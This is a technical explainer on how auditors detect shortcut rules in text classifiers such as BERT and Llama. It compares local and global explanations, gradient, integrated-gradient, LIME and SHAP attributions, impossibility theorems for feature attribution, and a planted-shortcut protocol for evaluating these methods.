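# Comparing explanation techniques for finding shortcuts and global behaviour in text classifiers

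## Text classifiers, shortcuts, and local and global explanations

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as toxic or harmless, positive or negative. Websites use classifiers to moderate comments, and companies use them to sort reviews. Most classifiers today learn the task from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule they learn, and it may fit the examples but have little to do with the task. If the favourable reviews in the training data often mention one director, a classifier can score well by looking for his name. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

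Explanation techniques try to recover the rule that a trained classifier uses. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for a classifier, wants a list of the shortcuts it uses and an account of what it does across all its inputs, most of which no person will ever read.

### From a review to a label

A classifier given the short film review "Slow start, great ending. 7/10" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens are "slow", "start", a comma, "great", "ending", a full stop, "7", "/" and "10". The classifier then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token and mixes in information from other tokens, so after a layer or two the vector for "10" also reflects the "7/" before it. The vectors that a layer computes are called its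 activations.

The last step depends on the kind of model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder: every token can draw on every other token, before or after it. The base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Developers fine-tune it, which means that they add a small output layer and continue the training on labelled examples. BERT puts a special marker in front of the text, and the output layer takes the marker's final activation *h* as a stand-in for the whole review. For each class *c* it computes a score *f_c* = *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*, where training sets the weights *w_c* and the constant *b_c*. For tasks with two classes, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, write the step from score to probability as

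*p*(*c* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = σ(*f_c*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the token vectors that enter the first layer. A score of 2 for "positive" gives a probability of 0.88, and the review gets the label "positive".

A language model such as Llama works through the text from left to right, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The last token is therefore the one that has seen everything. Developers can attach an output layer there, as *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does with Llama-2. They can also leave the model as it is, follow the review with a prompt such as "Sentiment:", and look at the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. Only two of those scores matter, the one for "positive" and the one for "negative":

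*p*(positive) = e^(*z*_pos) / (e^(*z*_pos) + e^(*z*_neg)) = σ(*z*_pos − *z*_neg).

The label now depends on the difference between two token scores. It also depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of label words, so an auditor has to treat both as part of the classifier. For example, the same model may label some reviews differently if "good" replaces "positive" as a label word.

### A correlation in the data and a rule in the model

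Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that should stop holding once the data shift slightly. A classifier that uses the word "terrible" to detect negative reviews is not taking a shortcut, because the word goes with negative reviews almost everywhere. A cue that is in the data but that the model didn't learn to use is not a shortcut either.

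Auditors often blur that last distinction, because the data are much easier to inspect than the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* when *P*(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ *P*(*Y* = *y*). This definition depends only on the data, not on any classifier. The paper's example comes from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high for pairs with this cue as for pairs without it. This doesn't establish whether a model trained on MNLI relies on "never". A model relies on a cue if its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the cue and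 keeps the rest of the text fixed.

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a model trained on it does not mainly rely on. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the encoder RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a similar dataset called SNLI. With the premise hidden, the model still got 70% of the labels right, although the task makes no sense without the premise, so the hypotheses alone reveal much of the answer. A model that saw both sentences reached 91%. To test whether this model used the premise or relied mostly on the same clues in the hypotheses, the researchers took 300 pairs that a simpler model had solved and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The full model got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten pairs right for five of the six kinds of label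 change, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. This suggests that it mostly used the premise, though an average score would have hidden its weakness on neutral-to-entailment changes.

Conversely, a check on half the input can miss a cue that needs both halves. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a model that saw the hypothesis plus a single noun from the premise solved 15% of the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

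In *UNMASK*, a more recent and more direct comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspicious patterns out of MNLI sentence pairs and tracked how the model's probabilities changed. BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa on only 6. The contradiction cues that swayed BERT did not affect RoBERTa. Because both models had learned from the same data, counting patterns in the dataset could not have revealed these differences.

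### Words, combinations of words, and properties of the whole text

Shortcuts differ in how much of the text they involve, and this decides which techniques can find them.

The simplest shortcut is a single word. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained to spot toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in their test sample, then well over half of the comments containing the word were labelled toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). The word "atheist" was about as common in toxic comments as elsewhere.

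Developers have known about this failure for years but haven't eliminated it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares an early and a later version of a toxicity model from Perspective, a moderation service, and finds that the later one is less biased but still biased. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a collection of queer slang in which every example is harmless, so any example flagged as toxic is a false positive. A classifier from the pipeline that filtered the Dolma training corpus flags 7.81% of the examples, and HateBERT flags 31.16%. These rates alone don't prove which words cause the errors, though the classifiers do worst on examples with reclaimed slurs.

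Other shortcuts need several tokens at once. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a tool that looks for a small edit that flips a prediction, and applied it to a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB film reviews. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of one warm review made the prediction negative, although every sentence of praise remained. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a post also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe the reverse case, where "7 out of 10" can produce a positive label even when the rest of the review is hostile. A "7" by itself could be a running time or a date, and the cue exists only when the tokens stand together in the right order.

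Some shortcuts depend on properties that no single word carries. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Models could learn this rule from the training data, where 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. To test this, they wrote HANS, a test set in which the rule often fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they tested, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on examples where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

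Larger models have reduced the problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that versions of LLaMA and Qwen score 39.2% and 45.1% on the HANS pairs without entailment, before the paper's remedy is applied. Both scores are far better than BERT's but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. However, the training set was small, so the scores may be higher or lower than those of a model trained on the full data.

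Style and topic also belong in this group. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, added cues of increasing abstraction to training data, pairing each cue with certain labels. They then tested BERT twice, once with the same pairing and once with the pairing reversed.

| Cue that went with the label | Task | Accuracy, same pairing | Accuracy, reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
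| The word "honestly" | Emotion | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 phrases like "honestly" | Emotion | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A country name or a city name | Emotion | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual language | Emotion | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| The manner of Shakespeare or of Hemingway | Emotion | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Remarks on a beer's aroma or on its appearance | Rating of its taste and feel | 78.8% | 66.4% |
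| Praise or criticism of the aroma | Rating of its taste and feel | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The beer rows use different data, so their smaller drops can't be compared directly with the others. Within the emotion task, formality misled BERT more than a set of synonyms did, so a model can easily learn a cue that people find hard to point to. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that size did not guarantee resistance to shortcuts.

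### A recent case: detecting misinformation

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent test of such cues, examined seven detectors on 16 datasets. The detectors label news and social media posts as real or fake. Two were language models that simply answered a prompt, two were small networks on top of the encoders BERT and DeBERTa, and three used methods meant to remove bias.

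The first half of the study does not alter the texts. The researchers labelled every text for sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable its wording is), then split the data so that the pairing of cue and label flips between training and test. For example, if the fake items in training are mostly negative in tone, those in the test are mostly positive. On Pheme, a dataset of rumours, DeBERTa scored 89.7% with a random training set of equal size but 31.0% with the sentiment split. Scores on other datasets hardly changed, and a few improved. Some of the test sets also look tiny. DeBERTa's results for style on one Twitter dataset, 88.2% and 41.2%, match 15 and 7 right answers out of 17. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any single result.

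For the second half, the researchers had a Llama model rewrite the texts to carry a chosen cue, such as simple or complex words, and again flipped the pairing at test time. Under the word-choice cue, average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 7.0% for BERT and from 80.2% to 6.4% for DeBERTa. A detector that guessed between the two labels would score about 50%, so scores this low mean that the detectors were following the cue, which now indicated the wrong label. The three debiasing methods did little better, at 6.8% to 16.1%. These are worst cases, because in the split that Wan and colleagues formalise, the cue and the label always agree during training, so the data gives no basis for learning one rather than the other.

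Two of the smaller effects are hard to interpret. Rewriting texts in the voice of a young or old author, or of a man or a woman, lowered the detectors' scores by only a few points. But human judges could barely tell which voice the Llama model's rewrites were meant to have (their agreement with the intended voice was 0.035 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so there may have been no cue to learn. The two prompted language models also changed little when word choice was the cue, from 53.9% to 54.3% and from 58.8% to 56.9%. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, which seems generous, because these models were not trained on the paired data and so could not have learned the pairing, and their accuracy was already low.

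### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one text. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over a whole class or dataset. *ProToMEx* (2026) defines it as an explanation of a class that doesn't refer to any specific instance. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a global explanation must describe the model's behaviour across the entire input space.

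The edit from "7/10" to "4/10" is a local explanation. It shows what one prediction depended on, but not whether the classifier treats ratings this way in general. To find out, Ross and colleagues took 902 reviews for which MiCE had found a very small edit and counted which tokens it removed or inserted more often than their frequency would predict. When the edit had to make a positive review negative, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" topped the list of removals, which suggests that the classifier relies on ratings in general.

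"Global behaviour" can mean at least three things, though, and an auditor should decide which one she is after:

- **Which words matter across a dataset.** The count of edited tokens is an answer of this kind.
- **Which concepts move each class.** A concept is a property of text that people can name, such as a topic or a style. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library, produces such lists for a news classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller BERT. Under "Sports" it reports concepts like event summaries full of names and scores, each with a number for its importance to the class.
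- **Which rule the model follows.** *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) starts from local rules about a language model that grades texts. Each rule lists the concepts behind a decision and the concepts that spoke against it, and an algorithm merges and checks the rules to get one global account.

For the film reviews, a word list would contain "7/10" and a concept list would contain "numerical rating". Only a rule could express the auditor's concern that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when a rating is present.

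### The auditor's order of work

Three kinds of technique serve these purposes. Local attribution scores each token in a text by its contribution to one prediction. Tests of named concepts start with examples of a concept that the auditor has chosen. They find the direction in the activations that separates these examples from random texts, then measure how often a step in that direction raises a class's score. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. These units are called features, and some may match properties that nobody thought to name.

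All three produce only suspected shortcuts, so the auditor proposes candidates, ranks them, and then confirms the ones at the top. *UNMASK* follows this order closely. A language model searches unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The next check uses texts that contain the pattern but have a different true label. A candidate stays if the classifier still picks the associated label more often than it does without the pattern. Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava confirm that the classifier relies on the pattern by editing it out.

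Speed is a good reason to leave the edits until last. Running a pattern over a dataset takes almost no time, while MiCE needed about 15 seconds to find one edit for one IMDB review. The drawback is that the later steps can only confirm shortcuts proposed in the first step. *UNMASK* confirmed no shortcuts on sentiment data, including IMDB, and treats this as the correct answer. Yet Ross and colleagues had found that an IMDB classifier relied on numerical ratings. The classifiers were different, so the findings may both be right. It is also possible that no one proposed ratings as a candidate.

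## Scoring the words behind a single prediction

Local attribution scores every token in a text, so it can reveal the influence of a rating like "7/10" even if nobody thought to look for ratings. But attribution methods define a token's contribution differently, and their results can contradict each other on the same text. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a BERT sentiment classifier and a review containing the name "Eastwood". The gradient norm gives the name the highest score in the review, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. An auditor who suspects that the classifier reacts to names can't tell from these scores whether she is right.

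### Gradients

The cheapest methods measure how strongly the class score *f_c* reacts to a tiny change in a token's vector *x_i*. This is the gradient:

*g_i* = ∂*f_c*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) / ∂*x_i*.

A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all tokens. Each gradient is a list of numbers as long as the token's vector, so the user must choose how to reduce it to one score. For a gradient with two entries, 3 and −4, the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) is 5, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is 7, and the mean is −0.5. The mean is risky because large positive and negative entries cancel out, and Bastings and colleagues got poor results with it on BERT. The norms avoid this but are never negative, so in "Slow start, great ending. 7/10", both "slow" and "great" could get high scores, with no sign that they push the prediction in opposite directions.

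Gradient times input brings the sign back. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the token's vector and adds up the products:

*s_i* = *g_i* · *x_i*.

The result estimates how far the class score would fall if the token's vector were all zeros. The estimate is exact if the classifier is linear and may be poor otherwise.

The user also has to decide whether to explain the raw score *f_c* (the logit) or the probability *p* = σ(*f_c*). The choice hardly matters for these two methods. By the chain rule, the gradient of *p* is the gradient of *f_c* times *p*(1 − *p*). That factor is the same for all tokens in a text, so it doesn't change their ranking.

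A more serious weakness of gradients is that they can be zero for an input that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that *x* doesn't matter, yet setting *x* to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A classifier with overwhelming evidence for a label may be in a similar flat region.

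### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user picks a baseline *b*, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text and averages the gradients along the way:

IG*_i* = (*x_i* − *b_i*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f_c*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x_i* dα.

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to *f_c*(*x*) − *f_c*(*b*), a property called completeness.

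A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually get within 5% of the right total, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a simple check. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, more steps are needed.

Choosing the baseline is harder. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. For text, they recommend vectors of zeros because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, though they concede that no real text produces such an input. Bastings and colleagues list other options: the average word vector, or the vector of the padding, unknown-word or mask token. The choice affects what the scores mean. If the classifier gives the baseline a 0.70 probability of being positive and the review 0.88, the scores account only for the 0.18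 difference.

The choice between logits and probabilities also matters here, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) changes along the path. Using probabilities gives the most weight to the part of the path where the classifier is undecided.

The straight-line path used by integrated gradients is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and supply new proofs based on different sets of properties. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), scores along other paths still satisfy completeness and may lose only symmetry, which guarantees that two inputs with identical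 roles get identical scores.

The method found a shortcut in an early test on text. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, but the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

### LIME

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the classifier. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to run it. The method fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text:

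1. Make many copies of the text and remove a random subset of words from each. The number of words to keep is itself random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy *z* and record its output *f*(*z*).
3. Give each copy a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original text and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Select at most *K* words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.
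5. Fit a linear model *g* to these words by minimising the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies. The coefficient of each word is its score.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in their timing example, and Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000. Longer texts need more copies. The copies are random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

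The width σ is easy to get wrong. Bastings and colleagues set it to 25 and measured cosine distance, which is 0.29 for a copy that has lost half its words. That gives the copy a weight of 0.9999, so distance has practically no effect. If a program first multiplies the distances by 100, the same copy gets a weight of 0.25. Readers therefore can't tell how local an explanation is from the width alone; they also need the scale of the distances.

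She also has to decide what to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues treat a text as a bag of words and remove every occurrence of a word, so the "7" in "7/10" shares its score with any other "7" in the review. Bastings and colleagues remove individual tokens, so each "7" gets its own score, but a rare word may be split into pieces with different scores. She can delete the token, which shifts everything after it, or replace it with a placeholder.

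LIME's best-known success on text was finding a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are header words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Even with the headers removed, the classifier used the names of frequent posters.

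### SHAP and its grouped scores

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who worked together. Here the players are the *n* tokens. Let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of token *i* is

φ*_i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

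where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*. In practical terms, one starts with no tokens, adds them back in random order, and notes how much the output changes when token *i* arrives. Its score is the average change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the user has fixed what it means for a token to be missing, only these values have all three of the following properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent token gets zero, and a token's score never falls if the model changes so that the token's contribution grows or stays the same in every context.

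The difficulty is the number of sets. A review of nine tokens has 512, and a review of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰. Kernel SHAP, a variant from the same paper, therefore runs the classifier on a sample of copies and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy that keeps *k* of *n* tokens gets the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tokens from *n*. For nine tokens, a copy with one or eight of them gets a weight of 0.11, while a copy with four or five gets 0.003. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more words disappear. An earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), showed that this difference significantly affects how the methods divide credit when words have a combined effect.

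For text, the SHAP library uses a shortcut of its own, known as Owen values. It arranges the tokens in a tree, divides the credit between the two main branches, then divides each branch's share between its sub-branches, and so on down to single tokens. With a balanced tree, the cost grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. (A contributor on GitHub objects that the proper name for scores over such a tree is Winter values.)

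The way the tree groups words can change their scores. Suppose any one of three words is enough to trigger a label, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree puts the first two words in one branch and the third in the other, each branch gets 1/2, and the words score 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 even though they play the same role. If the user limits the number of runs, the program may stop before it scores single words. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* guide, it then assigns credit to whole groups, which suits text because neighbouring words often belong together.

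SHAP users also have to choose a mask token and an output to explain. By default, the library uses the mask token of the classifier's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and it can merge consecutive masks into one. The toolkit ferret, which is used to explain text classifiers, passes probabilities to SHAP instead of logits.

### Two toy classifiers

Two simple classifiers show how differently these scores can behave. One outputs 1 only if a text contains both word A and word B, and the other outputs 1 if it contains at least one of them. Both output 1 for a text with both words and 0 for a text with neither.

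The simplest score for a word is the drop in the classifier's output when that word is deleted. If the classifier needs both words A and B to output 1, deleting either one takes the output to 0, so each word scores 1. If either word is enough, deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so each word scores 0.

The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can be added. If the prediction requires both words, the first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each word averages 0.5. If either word is enough, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each word again averages 0.5.

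Each of the other methods belongs to one of these two groups. To take gradients, we let *a* and *b* range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and write the rules as *ab* and *a* + *b* − *ab*.

| Method | Score of each word when both are needed | Score of each word when either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
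| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, very narrow width | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who sees deletion scores of 1 would correctly conclude that the prediction collapses if either word is removed, but she might also think, wrongly, that each word is enough by itself. Scores of 0 are more dangerous because she would conclude that neither word matters and move on, although the classifier uses nothing else. Redundant cues are common in real text. For example, a glowing review may contain "superb", "masterpiece" and "10/10".

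With Shapley scores of 0.5, she would correctly suspect both words under either rule, but she could not tell which rule the classifier used. The difference matters to anyone acting on the finding, because removing A from a text changes the label if the classifier needs both words, but not if either one is enough.

The formula explains why the scores coincide. With two words, the value of A is

φ_A = ½[*v*(A) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)].

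If the classifier needs both words, the two brackets are 0 and 1, and if either word suffices, they are 1 and 0. Both pairs average to 1/2, so the average doesn't distinguish the two cases. The outputs used in the calculation, for neither word, A alone, B alone and both, are 0, 0, 0, 1 when both words are needed and 0, 1, 1, 1 when either suffices. An auditor with a suspicious pair of words should therefore look at all four outputs, which takes four runs of the classifier.

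Whether two words count as redundant can also depend on whether the explanation measures changes in the logit or in the probability. Suppose a classifier has the logit −2 + 4*a* + 4*b*, where *a* and *b* are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, deleting one lowers the logit from 6 to 2 but lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.881, so each word looks very important in logits but almost dispensable in probabilities.

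### Texts unlike anything in the training data

The toy calculations assume that the classifier's output on an incomplete text is meaningful, but real classifiers learn from complete texts. LIME removes about half the words from each copy on average, and a Shapley value also requires the output for a text with almost everything masked. If a sentiment classifier labels a row of mask tokens as negative with 90% confidence, any ordinary word may get credit for a positive label only because it makes the input look more like a review.

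Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 with images. If a network's score drops after a researcher alters the most important pixels, the drop may occur because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. They suspected that the same effect could distort Shapley values, which depend on mixtures of the input and the baseline. Researchers have responded in several ways, but none fully resolves the problem.

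One option is to stay close to the original text. A plain gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to it, and LIME with a narrow kernel width gives little weight to copies with many words removed. However, the toy classifiers show that methods limited to small changes miss redundant words.

In principle, filling the gaps with realistic text would be a better answer to the objection. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the average output over inputs that contain the known tokens, so if only "great" and "7" are known, the average is over plausible reviews containing both. Computing this average takes a lot of computation, and they suggest approximations that treat the tokens as independent. The SHAP library, which is the software most people run, simplifies further in its text settings by using a single masked version with no averaging, so the objection still applies to it.

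Retraining is another way to avoid testing a model on inputs with unfamiliar gaps. An older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate model for every subset of the inputs. Nine tokens would require 512 models, and the scores would describe those models instead of the one being audited.

Less demanding remedies reduce the damage. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME worked better in most of their settings with BERT's token for unknown words than with its mask token, and they suspect this is because fine-tuning uses the first but not the second. Grouping related tokens also helps. According to SHAP's documentation, if the tree keeps them together, their total credit doesn't depend on how the classifier behaves when only some of them are removed. "7/10" would then get a sensible total, though its division among "7", "/" and "10" could still be arbitrary.

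Finally, some auditors care about unnatural inputs, because an attacker can submit any text. *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025) studied two classifiers for cybersecurity tasks and found that the keywords LIME and SHAP identified could also be used to change the classifiers' predictions.

In most audits, it remains unclear whether a surprising score comes from the classifier, the odd input or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experiment that separated the three, so they turned to axioms, which are properties, such as completeness, that a good method should have by definition.

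### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Axioms don't guarantee useful scores, however. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove that methods with two of the most popular axioms can be no better than guessing at the questions auditors ask. (The "features" of the title are the model's inputs.)

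The auditor must choose between two hypotheses about one input, using only the attribution scores. For a suspected shortcut, the hypotheses are that the output stays the same when the input changes a little, or that it changes by at least ε. Her sensitivity is the probability that she detects reliance where it exists, and her specificity is the probability that she clears a model without it. Both are measured in the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always reporting a shortcut gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. For any strategy that ignores the scores, the two add up to 1.

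The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, the score of each input depends only on its own function.
- **A rich class of models.** The class includes functions that behave in any hypothesised way near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
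- **A distant baseline.** The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity. For all such methods, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so the scores give the auditor no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

A single input illustrates the idea behind the proof, because completeness then requires the score to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). In this example, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. A function that equals 1 everywhere near the input and falls to 0 at the baseline gets a score of 1, although small changes to the input have no effect. A function that rises steeply through 0 at the input, then bends so that it is also 0 at the baseline, gets a score of 0, although small changes have a large effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near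 the input can occur with any score. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant, and a positive score doesn't prove that increasing the input would raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues give partial evidence that the problem extends beyond worst-case models. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the true slope for between a quarter and half of the functions. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

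The theorems leave several questions about text classifiers open. Bilodeau and colleagues prove them for inputs that vary continuously and say that they extend to inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a text can hold thousands of different tokens, so the theorems seem to cover the question of whether a different word there would change the label. They don't obviously cover the case where a word is either present or masked, because the input then has only two values. The toy classifiers show that Shapley scores can mislead in that case too, for a different reason.

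The impossibility result also does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change has an effect. This guarantee helps little with text, because replacing one word's vector with another's is rarely a small change.

The biggest gap in the theorems is that they cover every function a network could represent, while training on real data may produce only a well-behaved fraction of them. The theorems show that completeness and linearity are no reason to expect SHAP to succeed, but they don't show that it fails on a particular BERT classifier. Someone has to measure how well it works, for example by planting a shortcut.

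An auditor can also skip the scores and query the classifier directly. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that changes the input at random *n* times and reports reliance if the output ever moves by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects reliance with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))*ⁿ*,

where δ is the largest change to the input and *L* is a limit on how steep the model can be. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs detect reliance on one input 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, the number rises to about 20,000. Direct queries are therefore practical once the auditor has a short list of suspicious words, and attribution scores are one way to draw it up.

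## Choosing an attribution method by planting a shortcut

An auditor who wants to use attribution scores to list suspicious words has to choose a method, and theory doesn't determine which one she should use. She can't compare methods by checking which one finds the shortcut in a real classifier, because she doesn't know what the shortcut is. Asking people to mark the important words isn't enough, because their marks show which words a person would use, and she is worried that the classifier uses others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, therefore recommends planted shortcuts, which provide a known answer about what the model relies on.

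In such a test, the experimenter puts a cue into the training data, confirms that the classifier has learned to use it, and checks whether each method ranks the cue at the top.

### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues divide the test into six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the attribution method should find, such as a word that decides the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the cue, set the labels as the cue dictates, and add the copies to the training data. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the cue.
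3. Train two classifiers of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data. The latter is the control model.
4. Verify that the classifier trained on the mixed data relies on the cue.
5. Let every attribution method rank the tokens of each test text.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The three types of shortcut are built from invented tokens that don't occur in the original data. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In the "token in context" type, that token decides the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the "ordered pair" type, two tokens are both in the text and the earlier one decides the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the review would keep its positive label.

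The synthetic texts make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels. These decoys make it harder for the classifier to treat a text as artificial just because it contains a strange token.

Step 4 checks that the classifier trained on the mixed data gets close to 100% of the synthetic test texts right and that the control model is at chance. Because the cue is chosen at random, about half of the new labels in a balanced dataset contradict the review, so a classifier that ignores the cue and judges the review gets about 50%. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the lowest accuracy for BERT was 99.7%, while the control models all got 50%. On unmodified texts, the average loss of accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points, so the planted shortcut hardly disturbed the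 rest of the classifier's behaviour.

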